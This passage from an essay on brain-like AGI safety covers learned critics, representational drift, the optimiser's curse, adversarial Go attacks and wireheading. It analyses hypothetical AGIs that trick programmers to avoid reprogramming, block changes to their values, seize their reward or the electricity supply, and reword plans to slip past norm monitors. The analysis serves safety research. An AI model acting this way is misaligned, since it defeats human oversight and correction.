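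An AGI that wanted to help might ask for clarification without being specially programmed to. It could learn to notice when it is unsure and when people like to be asked. But the wish to ask is a learned motive that may break down in new situations, such as when the AGI's supervisor is drunk or dead, or when the AGI could get the answer it wants by asking a leading question. If its motives were wrong to begin with, this approach would provide no independent protection.

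AI safety researchers disagree about whether such a motive would correct itself. Paul Christiano has argued that a helpful AGI would want to keep adjusting its own preferences in ways people would like, so starting with a roughly correct motive could be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky is strongly pessimistic, mainly because he expects powerful AGIs to care about future outcomes in a way that conflicts with accepting correction. Byrnes rejects both arguments. He thinks an AGI could care about both outcomes and being helpful, but he doubts that it would recover if its understanding of what people want began to shift. He is uncertain but leans towards pessimism.

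### Whether people could learn an AGI's concepts

This would be easier if engineers could look up the concepts in the AGI's world model. Byrnes suggests adding about 30,000 monitoring-only critics, one for every word in the dictionary, each trained to detect whether a thought relates to its word. In the office, people might notice that the norms critic reacted whenever the "seal" critic did, but not when a thought concerned privacy alone. But Byrnes worries that critics give only a small and distorted view of the world model.

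John Wentworth, who studies how abstract concepts arise, is more hopeful. He argues that a concept is natural if the same information appears in many places. For example, measurements of light around a town rise and fall together, and "daytime" summarises what they share. An AGI could form the same concept as people because it would help both predict the same world.

Wentworth expects an AGI to have concepts that people lack but could learn. Someone from a desert tribe may have no concept of snow, but could understand it after seeing some. Byrnes replied that understanding a new thing does not settle how much to care about it. If someone told him they could make a digital copy of a human mind and asked whether its wellbeing mattered, he would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and pay attention to his own reactions.

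Wentworth thinks an AGI would only need to predict how people would answer such questions, without sharing their drives. He tentatively expects that whatever produces human values can be separated from the rest of human reasoning. Byrnes doubts this because deciding whether to care about digital minds seems to use the same thinking as working through any other confusing problem. If Byrnes is right, a program that could predict the answer would have to contain something much like a human mind, which engineers would also have to make safe. So even if Wentworth is right that people could learn an AGI's concepts, they would still need a way to give those concepts the right values.

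Another commenter would require the AGI to represent the world in a form engineers chose in advance, such as objects in three-dimensional space. The engineers could then distinguish happy people from pictures of happy people without searching for the difference. But the AGI would probably not count digital minds as people unless someone programmed it to. The commenter also conceded that honesty might be impossible to define precisely.

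Byrnes has also considered matching an AGI's world model to one that people can read, such as Cyc, a large database of human-labelled concepts. He expects the match to be imprecise, with each model containing some concepts that the other lacks. He has slight hope for the approach because machine translation programs have learned to match two languages without any translated examples.

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes warns against relying on interpretability to make an AGI safe. Some learned knowledge, such as a charismatic salesperson's instincts, may be too hard to describe. Even if people could understand any one concept with enough effort, there might be millions. The concepts would also keep changing as the AGI learned, and a company that kept pausing its AGI to study them could lose to a competitor that didn't.

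In a discussion of these issues, a reader suggested simulating plans in the AGI's own world model before allowing it to act, so that engineers could discard a plan if it killed a large number of people in the simulation. Byrnes asked how they would know. He imagined a model with 10 million unlabelled units and a billion connections, in which a plan might be a list of a few thousand units. A simulation would produce more lists of unlabelled units, with nothing to indicate that people had died. He estimated that people use and revise their own world models perhaps five times a second. At that rate an AGI would produce 18,000 thoughts an hour, too many for people to check one by one.

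### The paper moon

If the engineers attached value to the wrong concept, the AGI might notice the mistake but not want to correct it. Byrnes and a commenter on his 2023 plan debated this using the earlier example of the paper moon. Byrnes argued that a moon-lover's existing values would stop them from settling for a paper circle.

The commenter replied that those values depend on what the person takes the moon to be. Similarly, someone who wants to make others happy but cannot tell a real smile from a forced one will in practice try to produce smiles. If someone already thinks the paper circle is the moon, accepting a correction would be a mistake by their current standard, because they would then be trying to protect a distant rock and would be more likely to fail.

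Suppose the engineers meant to make an AGI value human flourishing but attached the value to people saying "human flourishing" in videos. The AGI could let them correct this, or it could prevent the correction and make a million more videos. Its critic would score the second plan higher. If they had attached the value to the right concept, the critic would reject a plan to replace flourishing with videos. Byrnes's argument therefore gives a reason to expect an AGI to keep its values whether or not they are mistaken.

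Byrnes accepted that such failures could happen, but distinguished three kinds. Engineers might attach value to the wrong concept, an AGI might follow short-term desires at the expense of long-term ones, or it might misunderstand the facts and fail to get what it wanted. He saw no real human parallel to the first, because nobody specifies in advance what a person is supposed to want. For example, a bodybuilder who injects oil into his arms may simply want them to be enormous.

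The commenter thought these failures could not be cleanly separated. If you enjoy a burrito from a dodgy stall and then spend four hours being ill, you may never want another. You misjudged the facts, put the short term first and arguably wanted the wrong thing, all at once. He thought your desire would have changed if you had accurately pictured all the consequences beforehand.

They also disagreed about a child who eats too many sweets and is sick. Byrnes argues that the child really did want the sweets, and then a negative reward from the brainstem changed what the child wanted. According to the commenter, the desire had served the child's health all along, and the child was learning how to serve it better. In Byrnes's plan, the AGI would get no further rewards after the edit, so it would have no equivalent of the stomach ache to learn from.

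Learning about the world could still correct some mistakes. If an AGI valued the object astronauts walked on, but believed this was the paper circle, it would discover its error as it learned more. But if it valued white circles overhead, it could learn all of astronomy and still want to protect the paper.

The commenter was less worried than Byrnes about an AGI that acted before its values had matured. He expected that an AI would have to resolve the conflicts among its desires before it became very powerful, and that it would then be wise enough not to destroy something it might later value. Byrnes replied, as he also does to Silver and Sutton, that a correction may come too late, since an AI might release a plague today and regret it only tomorrow. Byrnes also said, half in jest, that he wanted an AI with good desires to resist changing them and an AI with bad desires to welcome the change.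 An AI could follow that rule only if it could tell whether its desires were good, and it would have to use those same desires to judge.

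## How continued learning changes what a critic measures

If engineers test a norms critic thoroughly and find that it responds to the right concept, their result holds only for the critic as it was when they tested it. A brain-like AGI would keep learning, and after a few months the same output could mean something different. Even a little of this drift could do serious damage.

Suppose the norms critic scores each plan, with higher scores for worse predicted breaches, and an alarm stops any plan that scores above a threshold. The scores of harmless plans follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful plans follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of 3.29. With the threshold at 1.645, halfway between the two means, the alarm stops 5 per cent of harmless plans and misses 5 per cent of harmful ones.

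Then the average score of harmful plans falls by one standard deviation, to 2.29. The threshold is now only 0.645 standard deviations below that average, so the alarm misses about 26 per cent of harmful plans. It still goes off for 5 per cent of harmless ones. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful, the alarm sounds about 509 times in 10,000 plans before the change and about 507 times after it, so its records would look normal.

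Three things could cause such a fall. Credit assignment, the process that attaches predicted outcomes to concepts, may have changed the critic. The world model may have reorganised, so that the critic's inputs no longer represent what they used to. Or the critic and the world model may be unchanged, while the AGI's behaviour or surroundings have changed.

### How credit assignment changes a critic

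Byrnes's rule of thumb is that whatever thought is active when an outcome arrives gets the credit for it. A critic does this by default if it learns by adjusting its connections from the inputs active at that moment. The credit can easily go to the wrong thing. For example, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, but later that evening she discovered she was coming down with flu.

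What a critic learns also depends on timing. If someone punches you in the back while you are thinking about last night's television, your attention has to turn to the punch before your brain assigns credit. Otherwise, thinking about the programme would make you expect pain. Some critics need a longer window, because bad food takes hours to cause nausea. Byrnes cites evidence that neurons representing a taste stay in a special state for several hours after they fire, so the brain can still link the taste to the nausea. One of his readers described a brother who ate mushrooms, got carsick on a mountain road later that day, and hated mushrooms from then on.

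An AGI's norms critic would have a similar problem if complaints arrived weeks after a breach. By then the AGI might be thinking about the person who complained, and the critic would learn to predict trouble from that person's name. Engineers could store what the AGI was thinking when it acted and replay it to the critic along with the complaint, so that the critic links the complaint to the right thought.

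Breaches that nobody notices also change the critic. Suppose it scores reading a private letter at −3 and has a learning rate of 0.1. Each time the AGI reads one and nobody objects, the critic gets an incorrect ground-truth signal of 0 and, working as designed, moves its estimate a tenth of the way there. After four letters the score is −1.97, so a veto threshold of −2 would no longer block a plan to read another. After ten it is −1.05.

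Credit also depends on what the critic already predicts. Suppose its output is the sum of the values of all the active concepts, and it divides each error equally among them. If seals and missing permission always occur together from the start of training, each ends up with half of the −3. But if the critic has already learned that seals alone predict −3, and missing permission later occurs together with seals, the error is −3 − (−3) = 0 and missing permission gets no value. Psychologists call this blocking. Byrnes describes credit assignment as "finders keepers", because the first good predictor tends to stay. An AGI's early training could therefore determine which concept its norms critic relies on much later.

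Engineers would have some influence over this, because a critic can base its predictions only on the inputs it receives. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes nausea, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the critic for nausea may get information about tastes but not about sounds. Engineers could likewise withhold misleading inputs from a norms critic, if they knew which inputs were misleading.

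Credit assignment also gives value to the steps that lead to a reward. When Byrnes got his first smartphone, he took it out of his pocket only to check Twitter. After a while, taking it out acquired a value of its own, and he did it without knowing why. He thinks the brain makes no basic distinction between wanting something as a means and wanting it for its own sake.

In an AGI, a high score for instruction-following might at first mean that a plan would complete a task. If tasks had usually required administrator access, the same score might later mean only that the plan would obtain such access. Byrnes has wondered whether an AGI could keep a record of how each concept got its value, so that people could, for example, trace a phone's value to Twitter and Twitter's value to some innate drive. He was brainstorming and does not know whether this would work.

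### When the world model reorganises

A critic's connections can stay the same while the concepts that feed it change. In Byrnes's scheme the cortex builds the world model, so recordings from the same cortical neurons over several weeks give some idea of how unstable a critic's inputs might be.

*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) analysed recordings of hundreds of neurons in the parietal cortex of mice that had already learned to run through a virtual maze. The mice's behaviour stayed much the same, but of the neurons that responded strongly to a particular place in the maze, 60 per cent changed their preferred place within two weeks and 80 per cent within 30 days. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

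The researchers estimated each mouse's position, speed and direction from a weighted sum of the neurons' activity:

$$x(t) = M^{\top}z(t)$$

Here $z(t)$ lists the activity of the neurons at time $t$, $M$ lists the weight of each neuron, and $x(t)$ is the estimate. A simple critic would have the same form. Within a single day, the estimates of position were off by 47 centimetres on average, compared with about 1.5 metres for guessing. When the researchers applied one day's weights to another day's recordings, the error grew with the number of days between them. A single set of weights fitted to many days at once worked fairly well, but significantly worse than weights fitted separately to each day. Letting the weights change by about 12 to 25 per cent per session was enough to match the daily fits.

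If an AGI's world model changed in a similar way, a frozen critic would gradually become less accurate, but modest corrections might repair it. This would be easier if the changes were orderly. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* describes earlier findings that drift within a cortical region is consistent with a rotation (or reflection) of the whole code, which preserves the distances between patterns of activity.

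For example, suppose two units in a world model have the activity (1, 0) for missing permission and (0, 1) for a seal. A critic with weights of −3 and 0 scores missing permission −3 and a seal 0. If learning rotates the activity patterns by a quarter turn, missing permission becomes (0, 1) and a seal becomes (−1, 0), so the same critic scores them 0 and 3. Rotating the weights the same way, to 0 and −3, restores the original scores. Engineers could work out the rotation from a few thoughts they could recognise both before and after it, though a larger world model would require more such thoughts.

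Testing a critic on simple reference cases could give false reassurance that it hasn't changed. *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* reports that neurons in the visual cortex of mice responded stably to simple striped patterns for weeks, but their responses to a natural film gradually changed. This held even for individual neurons that responded to both. A norms critic might likewise keep scoring a textbook theft correctly while its scores for complicated business deals drifted.

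A signal spread over many neurons can outlast changes in the individual neurons. Normandin, Ogallar and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary stable and dynamic prelimbic ensembles encode learned threat value*, gave mice a shock after one tone but never after another. One, 15 and 30 days later, they recorded from the prelimbic cortex, a region involved in expressing fear. Most of the neurons that responded to the tones did so in only one or two of the three sessions. Yet in all three, the population responded most strongly to the tone that had preceded the shock, and more weakly to tones that sounded less like it. The tones' learned significance explained this activity better than how much the mice froze did.

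The result comes from 12 trained mice with implants, and the researchers could see which neurons were responding in each session. A frozen critic can't use that information because its weights stay on the old neurons. But the neurons that were active throughout preserved the pattern by themselves, so a critic that relied on an AGI's most stable units might stay accurate longer.

Drift may not occur throughout the brain, and its causes may differ between brains. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* lists studies that found stable responses in sensory cortex, part of the hippocampus and long-term stores of fear memories. GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, greatly reduced drift in one part of the hippocampus by inhibiting cells in another part that feeds into it. They also found the drift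 concentrated around the transitions between episodes. If an AGI's concepts changed in bursts like this, engineers would do better to retest its critics after each burst than on a fixed schedule. But nobody knows how closely its world model would resemble a mouse's in this respect.

### When behaviour or surroundings change

Suppose an AGI that used to sort paper letters now manages email. Its norms critic may be unchanged and still score letters correctly, but the harmful plans are now different and may get lower scores. The AGI's own learning can have the same effect even in an office that never changes. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that the data an agent collects changes as its behaviour evolves, even in a fixed environment. An AGI that has found a faster way to sort letters will encounter situations that were rare in its critic's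 training.

Changes in behaviour can also look like changes in the world model. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* makes this point about animals. If an animal samples the same picture differently from one week to the next, its neurons may respond differently even though their connections have not changed.

Engineers could tell the causes apart more easily than neuroscientists can, because they could save a copy of the critic and a set of recorded situations on the day of the test. If the AGI later gave the recordings their original scores, its critic and world model would still work as before on those cases, and the engineers could look for a change in its behaviour or surroundings. If the scores had changed, they could connect the saved critic to the current world model. If that restored the original scores, the critic's later training had caused the change.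 Otherwise, the world model had changed and the critic had not adjusted to it.

### Critics that lose the ability to learn

A critic can follow these changes only if it can still learn. Neural networks often get worse at learning the longer they train, a problem called loss of plasticity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Dohare and colleagues found that standard deep networks lost all plasticity within a few million training steps when they had to keep learning new tasks.

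Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured the plasticity of critics directly. They trained agents to control three simulated bodies for a million steps and added random noise to what the agents observed or did. At intervals they gave the critic a small extra task, which was to reproduce its own current outputs with random changes added. They defined plasticity as

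$$P = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

where $L$ is the critic's error on the task before and after a set number of training steps. If the error fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the plasticity would be 0.8.

The critics lost the most plasticity early in training. When the task was to make a four-legged body run, most of the agents that did no better than chance had lost nearly all their plasticity, and noisier observations made this outcome more common. With the most noise, the standard agent's value estimates for this task grew far too high and training never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp consider such overestimation more dangerous in noisy settings than the gradual loss of plasticity. On the easiest task, however, more noise went with higher plasticity. The study ran each setting only five times and did not establish that lost plasticity caused the failures.

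The size of the problem may depend on a network's design. *MEAL* (2025) reports a notably smaller loss in agents that trained for more than 10 billion steps on a sequence of cooperative tasks. It conjectures that the loss was smaller because the network had a separate set of outputs for each task. Separate critics for curiosity and norms might benefit in the same way. However, the experiments measured the agents' performance and the inactive units in the network that chose their actions, and did not test the critics.

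One remedy is to periodically reset a network to random values and let it relearn. Bordne and Biedenkapp did this every 200,000 steps, and their agents learned the two harder tasks better overall. In an AGI, a norms critic would be useless right after a reset, but engineers could keep several and reset one at a time. *AltNet* (2025) describes a method like this, in which the critic that has gone longest without a reset has the most influence over actions.

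People monitoring a critic could easily mistake lost plasticity for reliability. The critic's connections would hardly change from month to month because it could no longer adapt to the changing world model.

### Byrnes's dilemma

Critics start out random, so they have to learn from reward to be useful. But as further learning makes their predictions more accurate, the AGI gets closer to wanting whatever produces the most reward. If the predictions matched the actual reward perfectly, the AGI would want the reward signal itself and might try to seize control of it, which is known as wireheading.

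Byrnes uses cocaine, which he has never taken, to illustrate the safer, imperfect state. He knows from neuroscience papers that it would give him intense feelings, but he is indifferent to the thought of taking it. His critics learn from experience and hardly at all from reading, so reading about cocaine doesn't addict people the way using it does. Similarly, an AGI could know that seizing its reward signal would be extremely rewarding and still not want to do it.

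In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes develops this into a general dilemma. He distinguishes learning facts from learning desires. Learning that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes your world model but not your desires, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it makes you want to do it again. An AGI has to keep learning facts to get anything important done, but engineers could turn off or limit the learning of desires.

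An AGI that does too much of this learning exploits flaws in the reward, for example by forcing people to give it good feedback. One that does too little keeps desires that do not fit new situations, and its concepts may break apart, as the previous section described. The desires it keeps could also depend on accidents such as the order of its training, which would make them harder for engineers to predict than the effects of a reward they could read.

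Stopping the learning after a fixed time might preserve the wrong desire. In ordinary machine learning, stopping early often helps because a network learns the simple, general pattern before the noise. Byrnes doubts this applies to honesty. He expects an AGI to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because getting caught immediately affects how people behave.

He is more interested in pausing the learning selectively, and thinks human compassion may already work this way. In his account, a learned model in the brain detects signs of other people. It learns only when the senses provide evidence of an actual person, but keeps working at other times. People can therefore care about someone far away without gradually learning that they can hurt that person without consequences to themselves. An AGI rewarded only for its visible behaviour lacks this protection,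 so each time it breaks a rule without getting caught, it learns that breaking rules leads to reward.

Engineers could let the norms critic learn only from episodes that people had reviewed carefully, and pause its learning the rest of the time. In the letter example, the score would then stay at −3 after ten letters that nobody noticed. But pausing also preserves mistakes. Byrnes compares such a mistake to a phobia of spiders, which, like the fear of heights described earlier, can sustain itself through thousands of encounters with harmless spiders.

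One commenter objected that "under" and "over" suggest a safe amount of learning somewhere in the middle, when an AGI could have both problems at once. Another argued that compassion is an unreliable model, because for most of history people living beside slaves saw nothing wrong with slavery. Byrnes agreed that people can be callously indifferent, but he regards indifference as the default for a system that learns from rewards. He is puzzled that compassion exists at all. In *My AGI safety research*, he writes that he is still quite confused about how desires would hold up under continued learning.

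### Freezing, recalibrating and updating

Freezing a critic takes the least effort and prevents unnoticed breaches from eroding it. The mouse recordings suggest a frozen critic would still lose accuracy as the world model changed. Freezing would also stop the AGI from turning successful plans into habits. Byrnes thinks this need not make the AGI much less capable, because it could still work out plans by foresight, and engineers could allow new desires as long as they stayed too weak to outweigh the important ones.

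Periodic recalibration means testing the critic on plans whose consequences people know, then correcting it. The easiest correction is to move the alarm's threshold. If every score had fallen by one standard deviation, lowering the threshold by the same amount would restore the original performance. But in the example only the harmful plans' scores fell, so the two groups now overlap more, and any threshold will miss more harmful plans or flag more harmless ones than before.

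| | Harmless plans stopped | Harmful plans missed |
|---|---|---|
| Before drift, threshold 1.645 | 5% | 5% |
| After drift, threshold 1.645 | 5% | 26% |
| After drift, threshold 1.145 | 13% | 13% |
| After drift, threshold 0.645 | 26% | 5% |

To do better, the engineers would have to retrain the critic. They would also need enough tests to notice the problem. In a test with ten harmful plans, an alarm that misses 26 per cent would miss at most one about 22 per cent of the time. With 100 plans, it would miss about 26 where they expected 5, which would be hard to overlook.

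The AGI might also resist correction. It could avoid experiences that would change its desires, as people avoid addictive drugs, or it could alter its own learning rates. Byrnes expects an AGI that cares about the distant future to resist by default, although people often welcome changes in their desires as they get older.

Continuous updating avoids the wait between tests. Rule and colleagues showed that a simple method, which adjusts each weight after every error, could follow the drift in the mouse recordings over many days. But the method required the mouse's true position at each moment. A norms critic would rarely get such reliable ground truth, and each update would bring it closer to what people happened to notice and report.

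The dilemma applies only to critics that influence what the AGI wants. If a critic's output is kept out of planning and training, it could match its ground truth as closely as possible without making the AGI want that signal. Engineers could therefore limit learning in the norms critic that motivates the AGI and continuously update a separate copy for monitoring. The copy would show what a plan was likely to lead to, while the original would show how the AGI would judge the plan. If their scores for the same plans began to diverge, this would warn people of drift, which the alarm's own records could not do.

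## When the agent's planning exploits its own critics

Drift makes a critic wrong by accident, and planning can make the problem worse. A brain-like AGI would constantly search for plans that its critics score highly, and some plans score highly only because a critic overestimates them. An ordinary search will tend to select these plans even if no part of the AGI is looking for errors. The planner may also learn which ways of thinking about a plan raise its score. An AGI that understood its own design could also change its critics, their training or the reward itself.

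### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose every plan an AGI considers is really worth 0. Its critic's estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The AGI compares many plans and carries out the one with the highest estimate, which here is the one the critic overestimates most.

| Plans considered | Estimated value of the best-looking plan | True value |
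|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |

Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. With errors of this kind, it grows slowly as the number of plans increases, and even a million plans would raise the estimate only to about 4.9.

Searching is still worthwhile if some plans really are better than others. Let the true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of $\sigma_v$ and the errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, both following a normal distribution. A plan with an estimate of $\hat{V}$ is then worth, on average,

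$$\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,\hat{V}$$

If both standard deviations are 1, the highest-rated of 1,000 plans has an estimated value of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. The critic overestimates the plan's value by a factor of two, but the plan is still good, and considering more plans would produce a better one.

Rare, large errors are much more dangerous. Suppose the critic is exactly right about every plan except one in 1,000, which hits a flaw. The critic scores that plan at 100, although it is really worth −50.

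| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a flawed plan | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | −2.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −30 |

Now the AGI does worse the longer it thinks. Engineers who tested this critic on 100 random plans would probably find no errors.

Byrnes gives a reason to expect flaws like this in *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026). An intelligent system has to come up with new ideas, which its critics haven't been trained on. They can only assess a new idea by matching parts of it to older thoughts and combining what they learned about those. An AGI might think of hacking into its own reward signal long before any ground truth has trained its critics to assess that idea.

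Search also weakens the vetoes described earlier. Suppose the engineers reject every plan that scores below −2 for norms. If a harmful plan should score −5 and the critic's error has a standard deviation of 1, the plan has only about a 1 in 740 chance of passing. But the AGI can vary the plan's details. If the errors for different versions are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 13 per cent with 100 versions and 74 per cent with 1,000.

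### Evidence from simulated robots and Go

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) measured this kind of overestimation in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. They studied agents in which one network learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly. They trained these agents to control simulated walking and hopping bodies, then compared the critic's estimates with the rewards the agents went on to collect. The estimates were clearly too high, and the errors spread to earlier states, as they do with any temporal-difference critic.

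Their remedy was to train two critics and have both learn from the lower of their two estimates:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\{Q_1(s', a'),\ Q_2(s', a')\}$$

This can make the estimates too low instead, but the researchers considered that the safer mistake because an agent tends to avoid actions that its critic underestimates. It seeks out actions that the critic overestimates, so those errors influence what it does next. The change was one of three that made their agents learn considerably better on standard tasks.

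Those errors came from training, but Go programs have shown that serious errors can remain in a finished system that plays better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained only to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it lost to human amateurs. It won mainly by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo rated its position as winning until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

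KataGo combines its value estimate with a search through possible moves. Searching further ahead made it harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. A later paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), tested three repairs: training on the kind of position that had caused trouble, repeatedly training against new attackers, and using a different network design. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat every repaired program, mostly with variations on the ring.

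In these games an opponent, rather than KataGo's own planning, searched for the mistakes and found them. A brain-like AGI's planner might do some of this searching itself, since it would also generate many candidates and keep whatever scored well. But the opponents trained over a huge number of games against a program that was not learning, whereas an AGI's critics could learn from each mistake they survived.

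### Thoughts that move the critics

Byrnes thinks a brain's planner and critics work at cross-purposes because they learn from different signals. The critics learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem will do. The planner learns to produce thoughts that get a high valence, so in effect it also searches for thoughts that distort the critics' predictions. He once tried not to cry while his boss was yelling at him, but his critics predicted crying, and he cried. The planner can also influence the critics. He can't cry just by deciding to, but he can summon a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain.

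People can similarly change how appealing a choice is by thinking about it differently. Byrnes imagines a prize of either five lovely plates, the same five plus ten ugly ones, or five ordinary plates. Some people might prefer the fifteen plates to the five lovely ones because they get more, the ordinary plates to the fifteen because the average quality is better, and the lovely plates to the ordinary ones for the same reason. These preferences would be circular. Nobody has run this exact experiment, but Byrnes bases it on similar ones. He expects AGIs to have some circular preferences too, and to resolve them as they notice them.

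An AGI could pick up a habit of this kind without any plan to deceive itself. Suppose it considers copying the private letter from the earlier example. It thinks of this first as "copying someone's letter", which scores 8 for curiosity, 1 for instruction-following and −3 for norms, a total of 6. Then it happens to think of it as "backing up a document", and the norms score rises to 0. Ignoring discounting, the temporal-difference error for this change of description is

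$$\delta = 0 + 9 - 6 = 3$$

The error is positive, so the planner learns to use the new description more often, even though nothing has happened in the world and the AGI has received no reward.

If people later label the copying as a breach, the norms critic learns that "backing up a document" can be a breach. But the planner could try thousands of descriptions in the time it takes a reviewer to label one action.

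Byrnes doubts that the planner has direct control over what the critics learn. He thinks a person could probably come to like something they hate by having the right thoughts at the right times, but that this would take skill and effort. An AGI might find it easier, because it could change the numbers in the file that contains its critic.

### Where present values fail to protect

Byrnes argues that an AGI would use its present values to judge a plan to deceive itself and would reject the plan, as the paper moon example illustrated. This protects against only some kinds of self-deception.

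For a start, the AGI has to recognise that it is misleading its norms critic. It never evaluates its habit of calling a copied letter a backup as a plan to do that, because the habit develops through small changes of wording, each of which happens to feel better than the last. Similarly, people who avoid every argument in the name of harmony presumably never decided to fool themselves.

The protection also depends on scores from the same critics it is meant to protect. Suppose an AGI considers replacing its norms critic with one it expects to be more accurate. Because the idea is new, the norms critic might output 0 while curiosity contributes 4. The AGI would then make the replacement, and if the new critic turned out to be more permissive, the old one would no longer be running to lower the scores of plans that violate norms.

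An AGI may already value the wrong thing. If it has come to value the reward signal, a plan to seize that signal will score well by its current values, and evaluating the plan carefully will only make the AGI more confident in it.

### Turner's objection to optimising evaluations

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in several 2022 posts that people were making the problem harder than necessary by imagining agents that search for plans an evaluator will score highly. Such an agent has a reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes, so its designers would need an evaluator that makes none.

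Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One comes to care about working hard, while the other comes to care about how well his plans would score in his mental model of his mother. The second child would be pleased to discover an odd plan that his model wrongly scores as excellent. The first child's idea of hard work may be just as imperfect, but he has no reason to search for cases where it goes wrong. If he noticed he might be fooling himself, he would want to stop, because he wants to do the work.

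Turner's argument fits much of Byrnes's account. Byrnes's AGI wants the things its critics score highly, such as human flourishing, rather than the high scores themselves, and a plan to inflate the scores would not usually increase flourishing. An AGI like this could use the first table in this section as a reason to distrust any plan that looked too good.

But the optimiser's curse doesn't depend on what the AGI wants. An AGI that sincerely cared about norms and compared 1,000 plans would still tend to choose one that breached norms in ways its norms critic had missed. Turner's distinction also doesn't stop the planner from learning to describe plans in flattering ways, since the training rewards this whatever the AGI cares about. If the first child's idea of hard work includes having a tidy desk, he may spend a lot of time tidying.

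The objection therefore helps less if the critics' flaws are more common. An AGI that isn't deliberately looking for flaws might come across one per million plans, and its good intentions would lead it to fix any it noticed. If it encounters a flaw once in a thousand plans during ordinary planning, as in the second table, good intentions might not be enough.

### Wireheading

In one experiment, researchers ran a wire into a rat's brain and let the rat switch on the current by pressing a lever. The rat kept pressing it, without stopping to eat, drink or rest, until it collapsed. Wireheading is named after experiments like this. An AGI could do something similar by overwriting the number that records its reward.

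Byrnes thinks an AGI might come to want this, but not inevitably. The AGI first needs a concept of its reward, and credit assignment then has to attach a high value to that concept. He distinguishes a weak drive, like most people's wish to feel good alongside other things they care about, from a strong one that overrides everything else. Someone with the weak drive won't necessarily harm others to make themselves more comfortable.

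In *Self-dialogue* (2025), Byrnes uses invented cases to argue with himself about how strong the drive would be. The pessimist describes a machine that gives you a delicious cookie whenever there is a wispy cloud overhead. If you could open the machine and take the cookies, you would never think about clouds again. The optimist replies that this is only because you can see the cookies. Suppose instead that someone has secretly put a device in your brain and presses a button whenever you look at a wispy cloud. You would come to like looking at clouds. If that person then told you about the device, you wouldn't immediately stop liking clouds or try to grab the button.

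The pessimist answers with the example of a smoker who hears about e-cigarettes and is completely certain that they will satisfy him in every way cigarettes do, while being cheaper and healthier. He may still feel an urge when he sees his usual brand, but he would accept a permanent exchange if offered one. The pessimist argues that a smart AGI would likewise make its important decisions by thinking about them.

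If the pessimist is right, something must explain why people don't spend their lives seeking only pleasant feelings. Byrnes suggests two possible explanations. People's social rewards may depend on what they are thinking as well as on what they do. People can also avoid experiences that would change what they want, for example by never smoking a first cigarette.

An AGI would find that kind of avoidance harder inside its own mind. Suppose it gets a reward for saying things it believes. Sooner or later it will say something it is only 95 per cent sure of and get the same reward, then something it is 90 per cent sure of. It can't easily prevent these small experiments, and its critics learn from them that the reward depends on what it says, not on what it believes. It will also have received many mistaken rewards from people, unlike the person who has never tried nicotine.

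Experience of many different tasks may strengthen the drive. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when training favours thinking about reward over earning it without thinking about it. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it was very unlikely at the start. This is a problem for engineers, because the CoinRun agents also needed varied training to learn to pursue the coin. The model is too simple to show how strong the effect would be in an AGI.

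Byrnes thinks the danger from a wireheading AGI comes while it is still planning, before it becomes useless but seemingly harmless, like someone in the middle of a drug high. The AGI would expect people to switch it off and repair the fault, so it would score a plan to wirehead for an hour lower than a plan to first take control of its computer, the electricity supply or anything else people could use to stop it.

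One of Byrnes's readers suggested leaving the reward out of the world model's inputs so that the AGI never forms a concept of it, but admitted that this would stop working once the AGI looked at its own running program. Byrnes vaguely imagines finding the concept of reward in the world model and disconnecting it from the critics, but engineers don't yet have the ability to identify concepts that this would require.

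### Resistance to having its values changed

An AGI that doesn't care about its reward could still object to the interventions described in earlier sections. In the reweighting example, doubling the norms weight made the AGI choose plan B instead of plan A. Its original weights favored A by 6 to 5, so by those weights it loses 1 point each time it faces this choice. If it expects to face 100 similar choices, it expects to lose 100 points, and it would gain by blocking the change even if its norms critic scored blocking it as a serious breach, at −30.

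This assumes that the AGI cares about the future, and so does Byrnes's explanation of resistance. In *The technical alignment problem*, he imagines an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop. It might first think of letting her reprogram it. That would make a cure less likely, so the thought gets a low score and disappears. The idea of tricking her gets a higher score and stays. An AGI with no preferences about the future wouldn't reason this way, but Byrnes expects it would also get little done and companies would prefer one that did more. People have preferences about the future as well as other kinds, and he thinks an AGI could too.

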